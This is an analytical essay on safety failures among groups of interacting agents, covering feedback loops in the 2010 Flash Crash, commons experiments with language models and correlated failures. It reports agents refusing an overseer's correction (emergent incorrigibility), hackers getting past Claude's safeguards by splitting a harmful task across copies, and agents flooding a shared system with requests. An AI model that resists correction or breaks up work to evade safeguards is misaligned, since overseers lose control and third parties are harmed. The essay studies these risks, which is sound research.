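The first term is the contribution of misaligned agents. It grows with *sᵢ*, the strength of each principal's preferences, so an agent that ignores an indifferent principal does little damage. *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures distance, and *n* is the number of principals.

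Inside the square brackets, *N* − *M* is the loss from the agents' individual errors (Lemma 5), and (1 − CC)(*B* − *N*) is the loss from failing to cooperate (Lemmas 2 and 4). The factor *r* converts the agents' scores into the principals' scores.

The remainder *R* covers cases where the agents, as a group, give some principals more weight than those principals' own scores would justify. This can happen even when the agents are perfectly aligned and cooperate perfectly, because they may strike a bargain that is efficient but lopsided. *R* can be zero when the agents all want the same thing, or when their scores overstate or understate every principal's preferences to the same degree.

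If each passenger's preferences exactly matched their car's objective, only the cooperation part would remain. It would equal (1 − 0) × (4 − 3) = 1, which is what the cars lose by both taking the autobahn. Perfect prediction would reduce *N* − *M* to zero but would not change this part.

The theorem gives an upper bound, so the principals may lose less than the total on the right-hand side. It also covers only harm to principals, so the calculation would leave out the restaurants unless they had agents in the game.

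### Can an agent fully model the others?

Manheim argues that even capable agents cannot stop making errors, at least in complex systems with many agents. Lemma 5 would matter less if they could. Any intelligence has to simplify, since even the game of Go has far more possible continuations than the universe has atoms. The agent's own actions then change the system, which makes its model less accurate. The agent is also part of the world it models, so a complete model would have to include the agent and therefore the model itself. Other agents make this worse, because a full model of a rival would include the rival's model of the first agent, which would include the first agent's model of the rival, and so on without end.

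Manheim supports the argument with a theorem from early research on control systems. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that a regulator (a device that keeps a system in a desired state) must have the same structure as that system if it is to be as successful and as simple as possible. Manheim reasons from this that if a system is more complex than the agent's model of it, any attempt to control it will be imperfect.

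The theorem supports less than this suggests. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth points out that the theorem's title is false if "model" has its usual meaning. By his account, Conant and Ashby proved only that the best regulator without unnecessary randomness behaves as if it first worked out the system's current state and then chose its response from that. The regulator need not actually reconstruct the state. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives the usual example of a thermostat that responds to changes in the temperature outside. It has to react differently to cold and warm days, but it can do so without a theory of the weather.

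Control can also be imperfect without being harmful. A $200 price cap on used textbooks would have stopped the fly book's price from spiralling, and setting it would have required no knowledge of the other seller's program. In the route game, a car can find its best choice without predicting what the other car will do. Manheim calls these failures unavoidable in some senses but thinks designers could mitigate many of them.

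A penalty kick gives a stronger reason to doubt that perfect prediction is always possible. Suppose the goalkeeper and the kicker are both programs that try to predict which side the other will choose. The goalkeeper dives to the side where it predicts the ball will go, and the kicker shoots to the side it predicts the goalkeeper will leave open. If they choose the same side, the kicker predicted wrongly, and if they choose different sides, the goalkeeper did, so more computing power cannot make them both right. At most, both can predict the odds, for instance that each picks left half the time.

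So some groups of agents could never reach a situation in which every system predicts the others perfectly. Imagining that situation still helps sort harms by cause, because one can ask whether better predictions would have reduced the losses, as with the three plans, or left them unchanged, as with the two cars. Manheim's argument gives a reason to expect some prediction errors for as long as agents interact, but it does not show how large they will be or how much harm they will do.

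### Agents that accept correction, one at a time

If agents are going to make errors, their principals will want to be able to stop them. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction, including being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes one way to give an agent a reason to be corrigible: leave it unsure what its human overseer wants. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. On average, acting at once is worth 2, while asking an overseer who always decides correctly is worth 6, because the overseer blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

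Real overseers make mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough may do better by not asking. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out where the limit lies when the agent's beliefs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The agent defers as long as

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² ÷ 2*β*

where *μ* is the value it expects from the action, *σ* is its uncertainty about that value, and *β* measures how erratic the overseer is. If *σ* and *β* are both 1, the agent defers whenever it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5. At that level of *β*, the overseer approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time.

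Agrawal and colleagues then put two such agents under one overseer. In their example, each agent controls an advertising campaign, and the overseer is a marketing manager who can stop either campaign if its agent waits for approval. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, so their combined value is 40% of the first plus 60% of the second. When the other campaign is off, each agent prefers to wait because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching.

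When both agents are active, neither defers to the manager. The first agent expects 0.39 if both wait and 0.41 if it launches while the second waits, so it launches. The second then expects 0.10 from launching too and only 0.03 from waiting, so it also launches. With both launching, they expect −0.10 and 0.10, respectively, instead of the 0.39 and 0.40 they would have expected if both had waited. Each agent launches because the manager might otherwise run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to be bad. Agrawal and colleagues call this emergent incorrigibility, because each agent would have deferred to the manager if it had been alone.

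It is unclear whether this case is a problem of error or of incentives. The agents predict each other's moves correctly and have the same interests, since the actual profit is the same for both, but they disagree about the quality of the campaigns. If both knew the true values and the manager never erred, waiting would never be worse than the alternatives. But better knowledge alone would not be enough, because an agent that is certain of its action's value has a *σ* of zero, so under the formula it has no reason to defer to a manager who sometimes errs.

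An earlier version of the paper gives a different example, which is outside the main theory. Two countries each have an AI system that watches for cyberattacks. In a crisis, both countries get a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one system acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. As Agrawal and colleagues note, this game has two equilibria, because each system does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If both expect waiting, or both expect action, their expectations turn out to be correct. The systems can therefore predict each other perfectly in either the good outcome or the bad one, and the countries lack a way to settle on the good one.

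Corrigibility carries over to the group when the values of the agents' actions add up. The other agents' actions then change the value of all of an agent's options by the same amount, so its best option stays the same. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for two agents and extend it to any number. But corrigibility can fail when the combined value differs even slightly from the sum. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from its action waits, because that is below the limit of 0.5. If its action and another agent's are together worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, it gains 0.55 by acting when the other does, so it stops waiting once it expects the other agent to act.

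What individual agents believe can make some groups safer. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) describes an earlier model in which agents can ask a human for supervision at any time. It works out what an agent defending against an adversary would have to believe about the game and about how rational the human is in order to ask.

Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks the problem extends well beyond corrigibility. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Anderson argues that safety properties often fail to carry over from agents to groups. One of his examples is a hacking group that used Claude for espionage in 2025. The hackers got past the model's safeguards by splitting the work into pieces that looked harmless and giving them to separate copies. The case shows that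 checking each agent's task separately can miss the harm the tasks cause together, although here the hackers intended the harm, so it was not unforeseen.

### How common the bad cases are

Lemmas 2, 4 and 5 each prove that at least one game, or family of games, turns out badly. The main negative result about corrigibility has the same form. These proofs refute the claim that a group of good agents must be safe, but they don't show how often real agents will face a game like the traveller's dilemma.

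Agrawal and colleagues describe emergent incorrigibility as "the norm" because they found it under many different rules for combining the value of two actions, including weighted sums and taking the larger or smaller value. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one odd formula. But their model has two agents that choose at the same time, cannot communicate and never revise their beliefs. They acknowledge that communication or taking turns could make the problem better or worse.

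Sourbut and colleagues also tested their measures on randomly generated games, the simplest of which had about ten possible outcomes. They changed one measure at a time while holding the other three at 0.9, and averaged the results of 25 games at each step. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment made more difference than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The overall pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes. However, the scores in these games were random, whereas people design roads and markets on purpose. Traffic rules exist partly to keep drivers out of bad equilibria, and market competition deliberately sets sellers' interests against each other.

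Applying the four measures to a real group of agents means estimating them from the group's behaviour. In simulations with 100 random games of various sizes, Sourbut and colleagues found alignment far easier to estimate than capability. Scores from a sample of outcomes are enough to compare preferences, but judging capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved and did not. It also requires observing the agents both separately and together, because how well an agent does alone is no guide to how well it cooperates. Finding out whether more capable models cooperate better in practice therefore takes experiments with groups, and a developer cannot find out by testing its agent only on its own.

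## Feedback loops between automated systems

Testing an agent alone also gives little idea of how strongly other systems will react to it. In a feedback loop, the size of a disturbance depends on the combined reactions of all the systems.

Suppose two trading programs react to each other's sales. For every 100 contracts the first program sells, the second sells 160. For every 100 the second sells, the first sells 50. If the first program sells 100 contracts for some outside reason, the second sells 160, the first sells another 80, the second another 128, and so on. Each loop multiplies the first program's sales by 1.6 × 0.5, or 0.8, so they shrink towards zero even though the second program always sells more than the first just did.

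Call the first sale *d* and the product of the two responses *g*. After *n* rounds the first program sells *d* × *g*ⁿ contracts, and if *g* is between 0 and 1, its sales add up to

total = *d* ÷ (1 − *g*)

In this case the total is 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500 contracts, so even a loop that dies out can make a disturbance five times as large. If the first program sold 60 contracts instead of 50 for every 100 of the second's, *g* would be 0.96 and the total 2,500. If it sold 75, *g* would be 1.2 and the sales would grow without limit, reaching about 3,800 contracts at a time after 20 rounds. The fly book's price grew in the same way, where *g* was about 1.27.

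A loop can also dampen a disturbance. If the second program bought 160 contracts whenever the first sold 100, and the first still copied half of whatever the second did, *g* would be −0.8. The first program would sell 100, buy 80, sell 64 and so on, and its net sales would come to about 56. But if the opposing response is too strong, the swings keep growing. With *g* at −1.2, the first program would sell 100, buy 120, sell 144 and so on.

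In practice, *g* changes as buyers run out of money, programs reach their limits or people step in. A loop that dies out in calm conditions may therefore grow when conditions worsen.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated this "Flash Crash". MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives an edited version of their findings.

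Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. The trouble centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and was then worth about $55,000. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The regulators did not name the company, but press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). The company's selling program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that factored in price and time, and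 the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

A volume target is a reasonable precaution in a normal market, where heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But volume also rises each time someone resells the same contract. Many of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and avoid holding much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. During those four minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the total volume. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the price fell about 3%.

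*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post about the regulators' report, attributes the crash to this loop between sales and volume. That explanation is probably too simple. If each contract the program sold led to *v* contracts of total trading, the loop's product was 0.09 × *v*, which exceeds 1 only if *v* is above about 11. If buyers resold each contract five times, *v* would be 6 and the product 0.54, enough to roughly double the program's sales but not enough to make them grow without limit. But the falling price also led others to sell, which added to the volume. The published totals do not show how much of the trading the program caused.

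By 2:45 the high-frequency firms were mostly passing contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but their net purchases were only about 200. Under the 9% rule, that volume alone would have justified selling about 2,400 more contracts. The price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds, and the waiting buy orders shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

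At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that the safeguard is meant to prevent chains of stop orders, which are instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level. It takes effect when such a chain would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through. The market then reopened with an auction.

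The five-second pause gave people little time to think, but it broke the loop because, without trades, the programs had no new volume or price to respond to. Some of the pressure to sell eased and buyers returned. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop. The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, before the pause, and it sold the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51, while the price was rising rapidly. So its selling was not enough to push the price down once other traders were willing to buy.

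Pauses had the opposite effect in the market for individual shares. Many firms had set their trading systems to stop after a large price move so that staff could check for bad data or a disaster they had not heard about. This was sensible for each firm, but when many stopped at once, few buyers remained. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only quotes left were placeholders that dealers post because they are required to keep quoting. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

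### Ordinary behaviour and good short-term forecasts

Kirilenko and colleagues examined E-mini trades from the day of the flash crash, May 6, 2010, and the three days before it. They classified 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders, using only the earlier days' trading. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Even with the slower market makers included, the total stayed below 6,000, so these firms could not have absorbed an order of 75,000.

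The high-frequency traders' behaviour did not change detectably as the price fell. The statistical relationship between their holdings and recent prices was about the same as on other days, whereas the relationship for slower market makers changed. This does not prove that the high-frequency traders behaved as usual, and the data excluded orders that never led to a trade. But the finding suggests that programs can make a crash worse without changing their normal behaviour.

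These programs were also good at anticipating prices about a second ahead. On the three earlier days, when they bought more than they sold in one second, the price tended to rise in the next. Just before the highest price buyers were offering dropped, the programs accounted for about 55% of the sales that used up waiting buy orders, compared with 34% in general. The pattern on the day of the crash was similar. Slightly better forecasts would have helped a firm sell before the others, but would not have helped stop the fall.

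A longer forecast would have been far more useful. Anyone certain that the price would recover by 3:08 could have bought at the bottom for a quick profit, and enough such buyers would have prevented the crash. The fund company would also have had a good reason to sell more slowly. Perfect prediction would probably have removed most of the harm. Without it, incentives are part of the problem. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model by Huang and Wang in which being constantly ready to buy is costly, so traders keep too little capacity to absorb a large, temporary wave of selling, and the market can crash without any bad news.

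### The dispute over the selling program

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), disputed the emphasis on one seller, pointing out that the seller's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. This defence is weak because much of that volume came from traders reselling the same contracts.

Net sales are a better guide. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts on balance, and those increasing theirs bought about 50,000. Without the program's 35,000, sales would have been about 45,000, slightly less than purchases. This comparison is rough, because the falling price attracted some buyers who might otherwise have stayed away. But it suggests that the program mattered a great deal, even though other sellers accounted for more than half of the net selling.

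Researchers have also disagreed about how the program traded. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data company Nanex argued that the program never placed orders that would execute immediately against waiting buyers, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do execute immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen also argued that the usual link between the E-mini's price and the price of a fund following the same index may have broken down.

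In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". The arithmetic supports this because the effect of a disturbance depends on its size multiplied by the strength of the responses to it, so a sale that a calm market would have absorbed can cause a crash in a volatile one.

### A manipulator among the programs

In 2015 the authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash. Sarao had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. Such orders make a fall in price look likely, so others sell or hold off buying, and the spoofer can profit from the artificially low price.

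The CFTC alleged that Sarao's program had put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini for over two hours before the steep drop. It claimed only that he had contributed to an imbalance in orders, which in turn contributed to the conditions behind the crash. Sarao later admitted to spoofing on the day of the crash. A 2016 CFTC order found that his program had modified its orders more than 81,000 times and that only 81 contracts had traded. At one point its orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the market.

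Sarao cancelled those sell orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. Cancelling sell orders should not in itself lower a price, so if they contributed to the crash, they probably did so by driving buyers away beforehand. According to the CFTC, Sarao tried to manipulate the E-mini tens of thousands of times between 2010 and 2015. Almost none of those attempts coincided with a crash, so spoofing was clearly not enough to cause one. In 2020, after prosecutors asked for leniency because he had cooperated, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times report on the sentencing, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

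One crash can involve malice, carelessness and indifference at once. Sarao's spoofing was malicious towards the traders he deceived, because his profit depended on misleading them. But it did not require a market collapse, and he was at most reckless towards everyone the collapse hurt. The fund company's choice of program looks careless, and the high-frequency programs sold regardless of the effect on the market.

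A manipulator can do harm either by starting a disturbance or by strengthening the responses to it. In the example of the two programs, the original sale was 100 contracts and the loop added another 400. If a manipulator had made that first sale, stopping him would have prevented the sale of all 500, but an honest sale of 100 would also have led to a total of 500. If he had instead raised *g* from 0.8 to 0.9 by driving away buyers, the same honest sale would have led to a total of 1,000. It makes little sense to ask what percentage of such a crash was malicious. Punishing the manipulator may be right, but the loop would remain, and another large sale could set it off.

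### Learning that never settles

The fund company's program followed the same rule throughout the crash. Agents that learn can instead change their responses as others change theirs, so they might eventually settle into stable behavior. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) studies when this happens.

In the model, *p* players repeatedly play a game whose payoffs are drawn at random and then stay fixed. Each player scores every action by how well it would have done against the others' past behaviour, and tends to choose actions with higher scores. The parameter *α* is how quickly players forget old results, and *β* is how strongly they favour actions with higher scores.

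Players with short memories settle on a single outcome. If they have long memories, the result depends on how competitive the game is. When players' interests tend to coincide, they settle on one of many stable outcomes, depending on where they started. When one player's gain tends to be another's loss, their behaviour often cycles or becomes chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until later behaviour looks completely different, even if nothing happens by chance.

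Adding players makes settling down harder. For games with very many actions, where the players' payoffs are unrelated, Sanders and colleagues calculate that play settles only if

*α* ÷ *β* > √(*e*(*p* − 1))

where *e* is about 2.718 and *β* includes an adjustment for the number of actions. The limit is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. Relative to how strongly they respond, a hundred players therefore have to forget about ten times as fast as two. In competitive games, the range of settings that lead to cycles or chaos also grows with the number of players.

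Chaos limits prediction even for someone who knows every player's learning rule. If errors in measuring the starting point double each round, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the measured quantity after about 20 rounds. Measuring a thousand times more accurately delays this by only about ten rounds.

The result may not apply to every real market. Sanders and colleagues simulated at most five players, because a game with ten players and ten actions each needs a table of 100 billion payoffs. They used mathematics to draw conclusions about larger groups. The mathematics matched the simulations well for two players with 50 actions each, but less well for five players with four actions each. Real games are also not random, and the players in the study learn only from the past, without reasoning about how the others are learning. However, they mention later work on six learning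 methods that reached similar conclusions.

Chaos can arise without competition. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) considered a large population that repeatedly chooses between two options that get worse as more people choose them, such as roads. Suppose the two roads take equally long when 30% of drivers take the first. If everyone learns at the same speed *a*, the paper's learning rule multiplies a small departure from 30% by about 1 − 0.21*a* each round. When *a* is 4, this factor is 0.16 and the error soon disappears. When *a* is 12, it is −1.52, so the drivers overcorrect by more each round, like the trading programs with a *g* of −1.2.

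Bielawski and colleagues prove that slow learners settle down, even if they learn at different speeds, and that sufficiently fast learners become chaotic unless the two roads have identical costs. The long-run average still comes out at 30%, which could mislead anyone who checked only averages. If *x* is the share of drivers on the first road, the total cost in this example is proportional to

0.21 + (*x* − 0.3)²

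If the share alternates between 10% and 50%, it averages 30%, but the cost is 0.25 instead of 0.21, about 19% more. The drivers have no reason to want these swings. Accurate forecasts of one another could prevent them, and slower learning would prevent them without any forecasting.

### Language-model agents in the loop

The arithmetic of loops applies to agents built on language models, because it depends only on how strongly each system responds, but the figures from 2010 may be a poor guide to how these agents behave. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* describes a constructed scenario in which trading agents in an electricity market follow one another or make prices chaotic. The learning models do not apply directly to these agents, since a language model often adapts by reading a record of recent events rather than by updating a score for each action.

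Speed is one difference. An agent that needs several seconds for each decision could not have taken part in the 14 seconds of rapid trading before the halt. But it could choose the settings for a faster program, and the fund company's mistake was in choosing such settings.

Unlike the Amazon programs, a language model should also be able to recognise that $23 million is an absurd price for a textbook. But it might not do so in the middle of a task, as Claude Mythos 5's mistakes in Anthropic's break-in tests suggest.

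A language model may also respond more strongly on one attempt than on the next. Suppose a loop's product is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.6 in each round, independently of earlier rounds. After 20 rounds, a typical disturbance has shrunk to about a tenth of its original size, but in about 2% of runs it has grown at least 36-fold. A developer who tested the loop ten times would have about an 80% chance of never seeing growth that large.

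## Shared limits and identical choices

Agents can also cause harm together without reacting to one another, when each adds a little to a total that none of them can see. Manheim calls this failure accidental steering, in which several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate.

In Manheim's threshold model, agent *i* controls a quantity *xᵢ* and tries to make it as large as possible. What all the agents really want is *G*, which depends on the total:

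*G* = *a* + Σ *xᵢ* if the total is at most *T*

*G* = *a* − Σ *xᵢ* if the total is above *T*

Here *T* is the limit and *a* is a constant, which can be 0 for simplicity. With ten agents and a limit of 100, if each agent's value is 9, the total is 90, so *G* is 90 and everyone benefits. If each value is 11, the total is 110, so *G* is −110 and everyone loses. Going from 9 to 11 improves each agent's own number by 22% but lowers its goal by 200. If the other nine stayed at 9, a single agent could go as high as 19 without crossing the limit.

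Because these agents all want the same thing, none would knowingly cross the limit, so better information should prevent the harm, but they need to know more than the total. With a limit of 100, if all ten agents see a total of 110 and each cuts its own value by 10, the total drops to 10. If each then sees room for 90 more and adds 90, the total jumps to 910. Each agent should have cut its value by 1 at the start, but it can work that out only if it knows that the other nine are about to make the same correction.

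In overfishing, Manheim's main example, the agents usually do not share a goal, since each group keeps what it catches. He expects the lack of a shared goal to make the dynamics more extreme. His other example is academic research, where people loosen statistical standards in different ways to get ahead, and together undermine an aim they share.

### A shared fishery

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, turned the fishing problem into a test for language models. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of one model share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then learn what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton maximum. If the lake is full, the agents can catch 50 tons in total, or 10 each, and the stock will return to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5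 tons, it never recovers. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories that pollute a river, use the same arithmetic.

Even a selfish agent can do better in this game by holding back. If the other four take 10 tons a month, an agent can take the remaining 60 at once and end the fishing, or take 10 a month and have 120 by the end of the year. But if it expects the others to take 20 each, it expects nothing to be left to save, so it may as well take the last 20. As with the two countries' cyberattack systems, either expectation comes true if every agent holds it. If the agents knew which month was the last, they would have another reason to take as much as they could.

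Several of the 15 models, including Llama 3 and Claude 3 Haiku, exhausted the resource in the first month of every run, leaving each agent with an average of 20 units out of a possible 120. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7% of runs and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. In a variant, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a norm before a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined them. The share of runs in which the resource survived fell to 33.3%.

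Piatti and colleagues suspected that most of the models could not work out how greedy choices would affect the group in the long run. When they asked models to choose a catch in isolation, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that could calculate the sustainable catch by forming beliefs about the others tended to make the resource last longer. This correlation does not prove their explanation, because larger models are better at most things.

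Stronger support comes from an experiment in which Piatti and colleagues added a line to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. On average, this lengthened survival by four months and raised the total gain by 29 units. The line applied universalization, the practice in moral philosophy of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. But it also gave the sustainable amount, so some of the improvement may have come from that number rather than from universalization. Either way, the agents' goals had not changed, which suggests that ignorance caused much of the harm.

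Talking helped too. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions from the four most successful models, overuse rose by about 22%.

### Newer models and scarcer resources

Many newer models do much better while the resource is plentiful. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports a similar game with six models, in which only o4-mini lost the resource when all the agents had equal power. Every model could calculate the next stock almost perfectly, so arithmetic was no longer much of an obstacle. When one agent had more power than the others, the resource's survival depended closely on how much that agent took and only weakly on how well the model reasoned. Six models are limited evidence, but the results suggest that a group can predict what will happen to the resource and still lose it.

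Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran the GovSim fishery with eight newer models and required each agent to obtain 7 tons a round or starve. Five agents therefore needed 35 tons a round, well below the sustainable 50. In a harder version, the lake's maximum shrank to 65 tons, so supply over the 12 rounds only just matched what the agents needed. The table shows how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Each figure comes from five runs, so one run changes it by 20 percentage points.

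| Model | Lake stays at 100 tons | Lake shrinks to 65 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 Mini went from a perfect record to losing every run. None of these models was among the strongest available in 2026, so stronger ones might cope better with the shrinking lake.

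Blatant overuse by individual agents had almost disappeared. Piatti and colleagues had counted overuse as a single agent taking more than the whole group's sustainable catch, and this happened in at most about 1% of cases. Yet even in the easier version, groups exceeded their limit in about 21% of rounds. The Mistral Large 3 groups were cautious enough never to exceed the limit in that version, but on average fewer than two of their five agents avoided starvation.

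*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at why scarcity makes such a difference. Four copies of a model each manage the supply of an electricity user that also produces some of its own. Each user needs 10 kWh a night and has 7.25 kWh of its own, which leaves 2.75 kWh to draw from a shared reserve, or 11 kWh for all four. The reserve replenishes fastest when it is half full. The experiment varies that peak rate from 13.75 kWh a round down to 9.17 kWh.

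GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could replace 11 kWh or more but overdrew it when it could replace less, even though their instructions warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group. At the lowest replacement rate, their requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace. By rounds 5 to 7, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it recovers fastest. Each agent could have avoided its share of the overuse by giving up about 0.46 kWh a night, less than 5% of its demand.

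Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what agents would do if they cared only about their own supply but foresaw the consequences of their choices. The result depended on how patient the agents were. If agents value each round at 95% of the one before, service ten rounds away counts for about 60% as much as service now, and these agents preserve the reserve. At 90%, it counts for about 35% as much, and they drain the reserve whenever demand exceeds its peak rate. The language models behaved more like the impatient agents.

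So the incentives did not force agents to drain the reserve, at least if they were patient enough to care about later rounds. But better forecasts alone might not have saved the reserve, since the agents may have foreseen the shortage and given it little weight. The agents also could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken, which made the problem harder than in GovSim.

### Why copies of one model choose alike

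Computer systems have shared limits as well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents quickly set up background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

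This tactic can make sense for each agent. Suppose ten agents compete for 100 places and the system picks requests at random. If each agent asks once a minute, it can expect ten places. If one agent switches to 30 requests a second, it makes 1,800 a minute while the other nine make nine in total, so it gets nearly every place. If all ten switch, each can again expect ten places, but the system must handle 18,000 requests a minute instead of 10. Manheim describes a similar trap, in which agents receive shares of a resource in proportion to their bids and waste their funds outbidding one another. As with the restaurant assistants, an agent that holds back alone only loses its places, even if it foresees the flood of requests.

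Anthropic does not say how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had asked less often, so the figures measure the agents' wasted effort but not the work they lost.

The flood occurred only because many agents used the same tactic, and copies of one model often choose the same tactic. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Copies with the same instructions and information assign the same probabilities, so if one option is much more likely than the rest, most copies choose it, even without communicating or imitating one another. As Anthropic points out, agents differ only in their context, the software around them and the underlying model.

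In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from the 30 would have had at least a 35% chance of choosing the same name. In a writing workshop with no assigned subject, multiple agents in multiple runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group had to create something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

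Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. The agents all settled on the same strategy and defected, or stopped cooperating, at the same time. As a result, none of them got the benefit of defecting alone, and their overall scores dropped sharply.

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows why copies of a model often fail to coordinate, even though each can predict the other by asking what it would do itself. Two copies of a Qwen model had to collect eight objects without talking, and when both chose the same object, neither got it. Like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction, both agents saw the problem but made the same correction.

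If two agents choose independently with the same probabilities among *K* options, the chance that they choose differently is at most 1 − 1/*K*. With eight objects, that is 7/8. Clearing all eight objects in four rounds without a collision therefore has a probability of at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

This holds however capable the model is, unless something makes the agents' probabilities differ. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" was not enough by itself, because the labels did not specify who should take what.

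The agents predicted each other correctly only about 30% of the time in this task. They were right more than 90% of the time in a task where both had to choose the same object, but they did well at that task even without predicting. Prediction helped them divide the objects, raising the success rate from 41% to 73%. Yuan and colleagues raised it to 99% by having each agent work out a division of labour from what both could see, then take the part matching its label.

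The difference was greater in GovSim without discussion. The resource lasted for an average of 26.5% of the 12 rounds with ordinary reasoning, 32.2% when agents predicted one another and 85.2% when they worked out a division. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expected the others to harvest had a reason to harvest first. Even an accurate prediction could therefore help deplete the resource.

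### When many systems make the same mistake

Similarity is most dangerous when the shared choice is a mistake. In a correlated failure, many systems fail in the same way at the same time because they share a model, data or a situation. Suppose a company uses 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on any given day, and can cope with up to nine failures at once. If the failures are independent, ten or more will occur on the same day about once in 13 million days. If a shared flaw makes all the agents fail together, the company will face 100 failures at once about once in 100 days. In both cases, an average of one agent fails per day, so testing each agent's reliability separately would not distinguish them.

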